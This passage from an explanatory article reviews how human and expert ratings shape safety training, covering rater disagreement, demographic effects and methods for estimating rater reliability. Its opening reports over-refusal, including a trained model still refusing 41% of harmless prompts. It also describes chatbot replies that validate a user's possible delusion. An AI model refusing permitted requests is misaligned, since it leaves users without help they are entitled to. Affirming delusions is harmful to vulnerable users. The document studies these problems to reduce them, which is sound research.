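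Other work suggests that developers can reduce false alarms without missing much more harm. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) replaced human raters with a language model that recorded facts about each request and response, such as the subject and whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Fixed rules then turned these facts into a ranking. A helpful answer to a harmless request ranked highest, an unjustified refusal second lowest, and a harmful answer lowest.

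Lyu and Rahmani compared two ways of labelling the same 465 pairs of responses. The labelling model either interpreted each request once and used that interpretation for both responses, or interpreted the request again for each response. A model trained on the first set of labels refused 3 percentage points fewer harmless requests, with no detectable change in how often it refused toxic ones. It still refused 41% of 1,319 harmless prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones. This was a small, exploratory experiment on one model, but it suggests that some over-refusal comes from misreading the request.

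Studies of over-refusal also depend on a person or model recognising harm and refusals correctly. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) had people check an AI rater's verdicts on 152 responses. They reclassified as safe about 11% of the responses it had rated unsafe, but disagreed with fewer than 2% of its "safe" verdicts. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a follow-up check found that 36.5% of the responses an AI rater had counted as refusals were probably not refusals. Most of the correction affected one small model that tended to ramble off topic. A developer who uses an AI rater to measure over-refusal should therefore have people check a sample of its verdicts.

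### Harm that takes a specialist to judge

The labels in Lyu and Rahmani's experiment record whether a response contains useful information, but they do not distinguish harmful instructions from safe, informative answers. Most people could not make that distinction in advanced biology or chemistry either. An untrained rater may miss the detail that makes an answer dangerous, or flag ordinary textbook material because it names a toxic substance. A specialist can avoid both mistakes, and so is more likely to judge like C.

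In system cards, the safety reports released with new models, developers describe asking biologists, chemists and security specialists to probe a model or grade its answers. The specialists judge whether the information is accurate and complete, and whether it would give someone with harmful intentions more help than they could easily get elsewhere. These judgements mainly inform decisions about safeguards and release. They are not evidence of how a model would change if specialists supplied the preference comparisons used in training.

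Rating replies about mental health also requires expertise. Suppose a user says that aircraft are following them and stealing their thoughts. An untrained rater may prefer a warm reply that accepts the story as true, while a clinician may recognise a possible delusion and prefer a reply that takes the person's fear seriously without confirming the belief.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped the company with such cases. Some wrote ideal responses, some rated responses for safety, and others advised on what the model should do. Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 responses from an updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found fewer undesirable responses than with GPT-4o in all three areas they examined:

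- 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms
- 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm
- 42% fewer in conversations where users seemed emotionally dependent on the model

These are substantial improvements by the standards of people qualified to judge. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides the clinicians' contribution, and OpenAI did not train a comparison model with ratings from non-clinicians. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing clinicians.

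OpenAI also does not report how often the updated model treated an ordinary conversation as a crisis. This rate matters because real emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. A detection system as accurate as rater C would catch 95 of them but also flag about 20,000 other messages. OpenAI makes the same point using a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is very accurate.

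When OpenAI made a different change to ChatGPT, to help it recognise risks that emerge over a conversation, it did check the effect on everyday chats. Responses written with and without the new safety information were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time, a rate similar to that among InstructGPT's raters. If chance would give 50% agreement, that is a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. So even when a developer hires people with the right training, about one judgement in four may depend on which of them it asks.

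## What does a model learn when qualified raters disagree about harm?

When raters disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did, the cause could be carelessness, unclear instructions, or different beliefs about good care. A model trained on the ratings may learn something different in each case.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the responses. The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, two about potential harm and six about quality. They used a shared rubric that described each score, and before rating they spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences. They did not know which model had written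 which response.

The raters still agreed very little, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

Averaging several raters' scores increases reliability. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the average of n similar raters' scores has a reliability of nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The last column of the table shows how many psychiatrists a developer would need, by this formula, to reach a reliability of 0.75.

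| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

A panel of 32 psychiatrists would be reliable in the sense that another 32 like them would give much the same averages, but the individual psychiatrists could disagree as much as before.

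Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although it was slightly higher on hallucinations. On average, scores lay 0.602 points from the psychiatrists' mean for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for responses that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points.

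Psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. The paper cites trials of a standard diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, and a review that found clinicians' predictions of suicide only slightly better than chance. The three psychiatrists had only one message and one reply to work from, without the patient's history and manner that those clinicians could draw on.

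### Three ideas of a good answer

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different approaches.

The first psychiatrist put safety first, and usually passed a response that did no active harm, even if it offered little help. The second cared most about engagement, or whether the user would go on to seek help, and could fail a safe reply for being so cold that the person would close the chat. The third looked for cultural context and set the strictest standards, because a response that works in one community may be wrong for another.

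These approaches differed most on boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly a model states its limits. The culturally informed psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. Their average scores were 2.13 and 3.82 on a five-point scale.

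Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have closed such gaps. The psychiatrists had already practised together, each could defend their standard, and there may be no correct answer to find through discussion. They add that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgement.

This seems too pessimistic for boundaries. A developer can decide whether its model must say that it is an AI and write the decision into the rubric. Both psychiatrists could then apply the rule, whatever they thought of it. The rule would make the labels consistent, though it would not show whether the reminder helps users. A rule for how directive a model should be with someone who is suicidal is harder to write, because the right answer may depend on facts about the person that neither the model nor the rater has.

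### What an average rewards

Suppose a user writes late at night that they have been thinking about suicide. The model produces three responses, and two psychiatrists rate them. The ratings here are invented.

| Response | Safety-first psychiatrist | Engagement-centred psychiatrist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an emergency number and ends the conversation | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Keeps the user talking but never mentions outside help | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
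| Offers brief sympathy and says vaguely that help exists | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If each psychiatrist would approve only responses they score 4 or higher, the response with the highest average is the only one that neither would approve. A developer might still want it, because it is the only one that neither psychiatrist considers terrible. But averaging selects it without anyone arguing for it. Both psychiatrists might have preferred a fourth response that gave the number and kept talking, but if no model wrote one, the average scores can't show that.

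Preference comparisons give a different result because the two psychiatrists choose opposite winners in every pair of responses. If the pool contains equal numbers of each kind of psychiatrist, every response wins half of its comparisons and the reward model scores all three the same. What the model learns could then depend on an unrelated feature that both kinds like, such as length.

Now suppose that 60% of the clinicians hired are safety-first. If each pair of responses is compared the same number of times, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first response a reward about 0.27 above the vague one and 0.54 above the conversational one. In the ideal case described earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.2, a model that started by writing each response equally often would end up writing the first about 76% of the time and the conversational one, which 40% of the clinicians thought best, about 5%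 of the time.

### Strict raters and opposed raters

Some of the disagreement that Jafari and colleagues measured would have disappeared if the psychiatrists had compared responses instead of scoring them. Suppose one psychiatrist scores two responses 5 and 4, and a stricter colleague scores them 3 and 2. The study's intraclass correlation counts this as disagreement, but both psychiatrists would prefer the first response.

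Krippendorff's alpha has the same limitation. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rater preferred any response to another. For boundaries, alpha was −0.203, which the paper interprets as one psychiatrist scoring high where others scored low. But the culturally informed psychiatrist came close to giving every response the same score, with a 2 for 332 of the 360. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly above zero, which suggests that the psychiatrists agreed weakly about which responses were better.

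The harm scores are also hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats a higher harm score as a sign of more harm. The culturally informed psychiatrist gave the highest harm scores, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. This psychiatrist judged the responses either safer or more harmful than the other raters did, depending on which description is right.

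The ratings also raise a problem for Coyne's advice to split a judgement into separate dimensions, because raters may not judge each dimension separately. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished them. The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for the engagement-centred psychiatrist, 0.40 for the safety-first one and 0.05 for the third.

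The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it cannot separate the approach from the person's own habits. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in each person's ratings. All three had trained in the United States, and they judged single replies to synthetic messages. A longer conversation might have resolved some doubts or created new ones. The interviews make it credible that experts hold different standards, but three people are too few to show how common each standard is. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

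### Many raters, and who they are

Larger studies can show whether people's judgements of harm vary with their background. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any question counted as a rating of "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. About a third of the remaining ratings were "unsafe".

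A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the majority of raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority's was "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. The raters may have missed harms that the experts saw. But these experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy that the raters did not share. The voting rule also matters, because a conversation counts as safe even if 45 of 104 raters call it unsafe.

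Raters' backgrounds do make some difference. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings together with a second set from India and the United States. It found that race, gender and age affect ratings in combination, and that their effect depends on how harmful the conversation is.

A person's group still predicts their verdict poorly. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets, including DICES. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same item, and the highest figure in DICES was 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

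In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) measured how closely each DICES rater's ratings matched GPT-4's. Agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much among raters of the same race and gender as across the whole pool.

However, a characteristic that explains little about individual raters can matter for a pool. Suppose a third of raters call a conversation unsafe, and the pool consists of two equal groups. If group membership explained 1.7% of the variation in verdicts, about 27% of one group and 39% of the other would call it unsafe. A developer would learn almost nothing about that difference from one rater in each group, but would see it clearly with a thousand in each.

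Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing a judgement into a baseline for the item, a shift associated with the rater's group, and a remainder specific to the rater. The remainder averages out over many raters, as random error does, but the group's shift does not. A reward model could therefore learn a group difference too small to notice in any one rater.

The average ratings in DICES are very stable. When Movva and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95, although a typical individual's correlation with the overall average was only 0.51. This shows that averaging cancelled out most of the random error. A pool with a different mix of people could still produce equally stable but different averages.

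### Models trained on different groups

In their experiment on gender-related prompts, Ali and colleagues tested whether such differences carry over to a finished model. They compared political and ethnic groups as well as men and women. They collected 27,375 ratings and trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, measured in odds, so if 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of comparable men would. Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals for emotional awareness, meaning how well a response recognises the user's feelings, and Black participants gave higher ratings for it than White participants.

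The trained models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the groups compared. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants'. In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original responses less favourably produced the better-scoring model.

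GPT-4o-mini gave the models those scores, which may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness more than another's. The check on its accuracy used two human experts and only 50 responses. A better test would have members of each group judge both models. Each group might prefer the model trained on its own ratings, in which case neither model would simply be more emotionally aware.

Agreement within the groups was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, and was 0.38 among both men and women. Women's ratings varied widely and their average differed slightly from men's, so a developer cannot learn how women in general rate toxicity by asking one woman.

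The same experiment compared ways of handling disagreement. Participants disagreed about 85% of the responses, which had about three raters each.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score, in points |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater chosen at random | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

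Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it replaces several opinions with one number, as majority voting does. The benefit seems to come from letting a strong minority opinion affect the result.

The rating scale had a similar effect. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 when the researchers converted the same ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones. Both results favour keeping the strength of raters' opinions in the training data.

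The poor result for full agreement is less informative because leaving out disputed responses also left much less training data. The original responses were unusual, since they came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Training that helps a model avoid such responses may help less with a subtle question about suicide.

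### Do raters explain why chatbots "delve"?

Raters' backgrounds might also affect a model's style. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. One popular explanation was that companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where these words might be more common, and that the raters gave higher ratings to the English they knew.

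Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for 21 of these words in collections of several varieties of English and found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety. The explanation therefore has little support, though most of the collections had only about a million words and may have been too small to show a difference in rare words.

Raters may also want a model to write differently from how they write. For *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several varieties of English compared pairs of responses in their own dialect. In each pair, one response used the features expected of a user and the other used a style meant for an assistant. The speakers preferred the assistant style 81% of the time and the user style 4%. In their comments, they described some dialect features as natural for a user but inappropriate for a model.

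In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters reward the words at all. They compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after training that included human preferences. The later version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often. They then generated pairs of scientific abstracts of similar length, one containing many of the words the later version used more often and one containing few. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, and 90% of the participants were from Africa.

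Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Training could amplify even this small preference. In the ideal case, with the penalty weight of 0.05 that OpenAI used for its summaries, it would multiply the odds of the model writing the preferred version by nearly seven.

However, the preference itself is uncertain. The paper's main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for this, and its figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, wide enough to include 50%. The preference also varied by word, and participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced".

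The study had no comparison group from the Global North, so it cannot show that the participants' region affected their choices. Juzek and Ward mention two other possible explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of these words were already becoming more common. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may also treat an impressive word as a sign of quality. If so, people from any region might make the same choice under the same time pressure.

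### Error or information?

One main view is that developers should treat disagreement among raters as error and try to reduce it with better training, clearer rules and more raters. The other is that they should treat it as information about how people differ and try to keep it.

Some disagreement is clearly error. The DICES researchers removed about 15% of their raters for poor work, and Juzek and Ward excluded 158 of their 400 participants for failing checks hidden in the text. Removing a rating from someone who did not read the response does not discard a real opinion about it. OpenAI's summary raters also agreed with its researchers much more when they were supervised more closely, which suggests that instructions and feedback can remove some differences.

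Other findings support keeping disagreement. The psychiatrists in the interviews could explain their standards, and the stricter standard for boundaries was consistent across hundreds of ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 75% of the disputed comparisons they examined in two datasets involved issues such as style, level of detail or an unclear request. Preferring a short answer is not a mistake, and training every rater to prefer long ones would only hide the difference.

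Neither view fits every case, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from noise in their own data. A simple test would be to ask raters to judge some items twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of items. If each also repeats their own answers only 70% of the time, random inconsistency could explain all of the disagreement. If each repeats them 98% of the time, most of the disagreement is stable, and adding more raters will not remove it.

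A stable difference between raters can still come from a mistake. Someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will give the same wrong answer twice. The developer should look for better evidence when the question is factual, and can write a clearer rule when it concerns the developer's own policy. The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when informed people would still differ after both steps. Consistent ratings cannot settle whether a group should then have the final say, which is a question about what Coyne calls authority.

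### Keeping disagreement after training

A reward model can fail to learn that raters disagreed, even when it is trained on every rater's choice instead of the majority's. An ordinary reward model gives each response one number, and Zhang and colleagues found that such models, trained either way, often favoured one response in a disputed pair about as decisively as in a pair on which raters agreed.

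They also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. These models scored 0.16 higher at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the suicide example, such a model could show that clinicians disagree about both the emergency number and the long conversation but all give the vague reply a middling score, a difference that a single average hides.

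The developer would still have to decide what to do with the information. It could train the model to avoid any response that a substantial minority considers dangerous, or to ask a question when the right answer depends on the person. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, so that each score is recorded with the standard used to give it. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. This is much harder for a general chatbot, because its next user may be in immediate danger or may just want advice about coping with stress.

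## How can a training system decide which rater to ask?

To send each question to a suitable rater, a training system needs to know how reliable the raters are. Developers hire raters largely because they don't have the correct answers themselves, so the system can't simply count how many each rater gets right. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates people's error rates from their answers alone, provided that several people answer the same questions.

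### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose three raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses. All three agree on 44 pairs. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 12 pairs, rater 2 on 20 and rater 3 on 24.

The method begins by assuming that the majority is always right. Rater 1 agreed with the majority on 88 pairs, so rater 1's first score is 88%. Rater 2's is 80% and rater 3's is 76%.

The next step uses these scores to reconsider each pair. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two raters on 12 pairs. For each of these, the chance that rater 1 is right and the other two are wrong is 0.88 × 0.20 × 0.24, or about 0.042. The chance that rater 1 is wrong and the other two are right is 0.12 × 0.80 × 0.76, or about 0.073. Rater 1 therefore has a 37% chance of being right on each of these pairs, although a majority vote would have overruled rater 1.

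The method then scores the raters again. For each of the 12 pairs, it gives rater 1 credit for 37% of a correct answer and the other two raters 63% each. It does the same for the remaining pairs, then alternates between the two steps until the numbers barely change.

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rater 1 | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Accuracy of rater 2 | 80% | 76% | 70% |
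| Accuracy of rater 3 | 76% | 71% | 65% |
| Chance that rater 1 is right when alone | 37% | 47% | 84% |

On all 12 pairs, the final labels match rater 1's judgment rather than the majority's. This is because rater 1 agrees with rater 2 on 68 pairs and with rater 3 on 64, while raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on only 56. If the raters' errors are independent, the best explanation is that rater 1 is usually right and the other two are often wrong.

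This example gives each rater a single accuracy and allows no ties. The full method keeps a confusion matrix for each rater, which is a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true label. It can therefore distinguish a rater who calls too many ties from one who picks the wrong response.

### Hard questions and scarce labels

A rater who receives the hardest pairs will look less accurate than an equally good rater who receives easy ones. Whitehill and colleagues addressed this in 2009 by estimating each item's difficulty along with each rater's ability. In their formula, the chance of a correct answer depends on ability multiplied by easiness, much as the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies β by the reward gap.

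Raykar and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier while estimating each rater's reliability. The classifier predicts the label from the item itself, and its prediction counts as evidence alongside the raters' answers. This helps when few people judge each item, which is common in preference data. A reward model could be used the same way, making it easier to identify a rater who repeatedly contradicts a good reward model.

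In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene approach to MultiPref, in which 227 raters compared responses. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the estimated labels using direct preference optimization. On Arena-Hard, its win rate against an older GPT-4 model was 45.4%, compared with 43.7% when every rater's vote counted equally. Giving less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagreed raised the win rate to 46.6%.

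These gains are small and did not appear in every test. With a Qwen model of similar size, the complete method lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply removing the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about also worked nearly as well as estimating reliability, and the Llama model scored 45.2% with this much simpler approach.

Part of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful comparisons. The method labelled 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, up from 12% with equally weighted votes, and the researchers left ties out of training. They also found improvements on HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were a person. Scoring habits did differ between positions, but this is weak evidence that the method identified reliable raters.

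Huang and colleagues also found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mostly to people who had judged very few comparisons, as one would expect from chance. If a rater is right 70% of the time, an estimate of their accuracy based on 20 answers has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, even when the correct answers are known. The margin is wider when they aren't.

### When most raters share an error

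The method depends on raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose 30 of the 100 pairs are like the two leap-year programs, where the neater program has a hidden bug. Rater 1 tests the programs and is always right. Raters 2 and 3 judge by appearance, so they both choose the faulty program in those 30 pairs and are right about the other 70.

The method starts from the majority, so it gives raters 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100% and rater 1 an accuracy of 70%. Nothing in the data corrects this, because raters 2 and 3 always agree. A system that used these scores to decide whom to ask would stop asking the only rater who finds the bugs. Adding a classifier could make this worse, since it would learn to favour neat programs and then count as another vote against rater 1.

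As with simple agreement rates, the pattern in the first example would look the same if all three raters were usually wrong. The method rules out that possibility only because it starts by assuming the majority is right.

A few questions with known answers can solve both problems. If the developer ran proper tests on ten of the 30 faulty programs, the results would show that rater 1 was right about all ten and the other two raters were wrong about all of them. The developer has to include hard programs, because ten easy ones would show no difference between the three raters.

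### Expertise that depends on the question

A single accuracy score also doesn't show when a rater is reliable on one subject and poor on another. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes an early system by Yan and colleagues (2011) that addresses this. The system looks for an item its classifier is very unsure about and a rater who is likely to make few errors on items like it.

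Daniels-Koch and Freedman brought the idea to RLHF by letting β depend on the question as well as the rater. They gave each simulated rater a speciality, with β at its highest in the centre and falling away on all sides in the shape of a bell curve:

β = a × exp(−‖b(x − c)‖²)

Here x describes the two clips the rater is comparing, c is the centre of the speciality, b sets how quickly expertise fades and a is the highest value β can reach. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which raters would become more reliable the further they were from their speciality.)

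Because x describes both clips, a rater is reliable only when both fall within their speciality. If each clip suits a different rater, there may be no rater who can compare them well. The same could happen with language models if one answer to a question about a workplace injury relied on medicine and the other on employment law.

The researchers tested this with four simulated raters and two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They compared picking a rater at random with picking the one with the highest β for the question. They also tried showing raters pairs of similar clips, which are more likely to fall within one speciality, and using a mixed rule that also favoured pairs the reward model was unsure about. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

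| How the system chose | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater | 396 (338) | 259 (186) |
| Most expert rater | 756 (334) | 890 (95) |
| Most expert rater, similar clips | 580 (262) | 950 (21) |
| Most expert rater, mixed rule | 794 (196) | 939 (71) |

Choosing the most expert rater more than tripled the reward for walking, a far larger increase than chance would explain. The improvement in balancing is less certain, because results varied so much between runs that chance could produce a difference this large with five runs per method.

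However, Daniels-Koch and Freedman told the system every rater's β for every question. They acknowledge that this would not be possible with real people, whose expertise a system cannot observe directly. Their experiment suggests how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help, but not how much of that benefit would remain if the system had to estimate β from the raters' answers.

### Acting or asking

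Asking a rater takes time and money, so a system should also consider whether it needs to ask anyone. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023, last revised 2026) describes this choice as a "hidden utility bandit". The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

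In the hidden version, the system either acts or asks at every step. If it acts, it chooses one of several options and sees the result but not its value. If it asks, it chooses a rater, pays that rater's fee, and learns which of two results the rater prefers. It aims to collect as much value as possible over time, with early value counting for more.

The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. For this student, papers about applications have a relevance of 8, papers about benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1, but the system does not have these numbers. In the example, 80% of the papers at ICLR are about applications and 20% are theory, for an average relevance of 6.6. At ICML, 20% are about applications and 80% are about benchmarks, for an average of 5.6, so ICLR is the better recommendation.

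If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML would be better. The student would rank the three kinds of paper in the same order either way, so the system has to learn how much more relevant one kind is than another.

The researchers' solution, active teacher selection, keeps a probability for each possible combination of relevance scores and conference contents. It updates these probabilities after every paper or answer. Before each step, it simulates what might follow from each action and picks the action with the best expected result.

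The test used 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The raters were three simulated professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, all known to the system. When the system could choose which professor to ask, it consistently earned more than when it got one at random, and it estimated the relevance scores much more accurately. With random professors, it usually failed to find the best conference and recommended all three about equally often. The paper charts the difference but does not quantify it.

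This result clearly favors choosing raters, but the choice was unusually easy. The professor with β = 0 guesses at random, and the one with β = 0.01 nearly does. If application papers were 3 points more relevant than benchmark papers, the second professor would prefer them 50.7% of the time. If they were 1 point more relevant, the rate would be 50.2%. Telling those rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers. Most of the gain probably came from avoiding these two almost useless raters, and a real pool of raters who have passed a screening test should not contain many like them.

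The professors also charged nothing, so the system lost only a day of recommendations by asking one. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the professors with three kinds of COVID-19 test, which differed in price as well as accuracy. The system had to find the best vaccine, and it did so while paying for few tests. A system that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial, but it did not learn which vaccine worked best.

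### Why a noisier rater can be more informative

The conference example also shows why a less accurate rater is sometimes the better one to ask. Suppose one item is known to have a value of 8, and the other has a value of either 6 or 2. A rater with β = 50 will practically always prefer the first item in both cases, so the answer doesn't help determine the second item's value. A rater with β = 0.5 will prefer the first item 73% of the time if the second is worth 6, and 95% of the time if it is worth 2. The system can therefore estimate the gap between the values from how often this rater makes mistakes. Over 20 such answers, about 15 would favour the first item if the second is worth 6, and about 19 if it is worth 2.

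Answers from very noisy raters also give little information about the size of the gap. By a standard statistical measure, the information in one answer is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks the better item. For a gap of 2, this is greatest when β is about 1.2 and the rater picks the better item 92% of the time. Compared with that rater's answer, one from a rater with β = 0.5 gives a little under half as much information, one from a rater with β = 0.1 gives about 2%, and one from a rater with β = 50 gives practically none.

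*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations. A system learned how much people cared about cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness from 100 comparisons, and could choose among 21 simulated raters with β values from 0 to 4. Choosing the rater whose answer would most reduce the expected error worked better than always asking the most reliable one. The system asked reliable raters first to find out which restaurants were better, then noisier raters to find out how much better they were.

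Part of that advantage may have little practical value. Noisy raters are especially good at revealing the overall scale of the three qualities' importance. Doubling the importance of all three would be a large error by the researchers' measure, but it would leave every restaurant in the same order. Noisy raters are more useful in cases like the conference problem, where the relative sizes of the gaps decide which option is best.

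The system must also know how noisy each rater is, because a rater's choices alone cannot separate β, the rater's consistency, from the size of the gap between the two responses. Developers can often ask raters directly how much better a response is, as Nvidia did when its raters chose between "slightly better" and "much better". One answer from a careful rater who uses such a scale well can provide as much information as many answers from a noisy rater.

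### Choosing the question and the rater together

The value of an answer depends on both the question and the person who answers it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes some systems that choose a question first and then rank the raters for it, and others that choose the question and rater together, for example by multiplying the question's usefulness by the rater's expected performance.

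*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) presents a method of the second kind for language models. The method gives every rater a separate β for each subject. At each step, it evaluates every combination of a rater and an available pair of responses, and picks the one that should most reduce overall uncertainty about the reward model. The paper proves that the rater with the highest β is not necessarily the best choice.

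They tried the method in a simulation and on PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. The method made its choices in batches of 50 or 100 to save computation. In the simulation, it chose 1,000 questions for 20 raters. On PRISM, it chose 5,000 comparisons to train a reward model, which then picked the best of two to four responses to each question. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that people had given to the responses the reward model picked.

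| What the system chose | Simulation, error in reward estimate | PRISM, batches of 50 | PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and raters | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Questions only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Raters only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the questions and the raters gave the best result every time. In the simulation, choosing good questions mattered more than choosing good raters. On PRISM, choosing only the questions was worse than choosing neither, and the complete method beat random choice by just 0.5 to 1.0 points out of 100. The difference was larger on some outside benchmarks. For example, the reward model's accuracy rose from 79% to 91% on an easy set of comparisons, but only from 53% to 58% on Python code, where guessing would give 50%.

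Only one person rated each PRISM conversation, so the experiment could not test how someone else would have answered the same question. It also used 14 groups of raters instead of individual raters. Knowing a person's group helps little in predicting how they judge harmful content, and it may help just as little in predicting how reliable they are.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their proof that a developer should not ask only lawyers to compare answers about law, because people from other fields can provide valuable insights. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which concerns raters who agree about what makes a good answer and make random mistakes. People without legal training are likely to make the same mistakes, such as trusting a confident answer that cites a repealed law, and those shared mistakes do not reveal how much better one answer is than the other.

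### Can a system estimate β?

With real raters, the system has to learn β and the reward model from the same answers. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving every rater the same comparison. If a rater picks the better response with probability P, then ln(P / (1 − P)) equals β multiplied by the reward gap between the two responses. The gap is the same for every rater, so the system can compare their β values without knowing its size. A rater with P = 95% would have a β about three times that of a rater with P = 73%.

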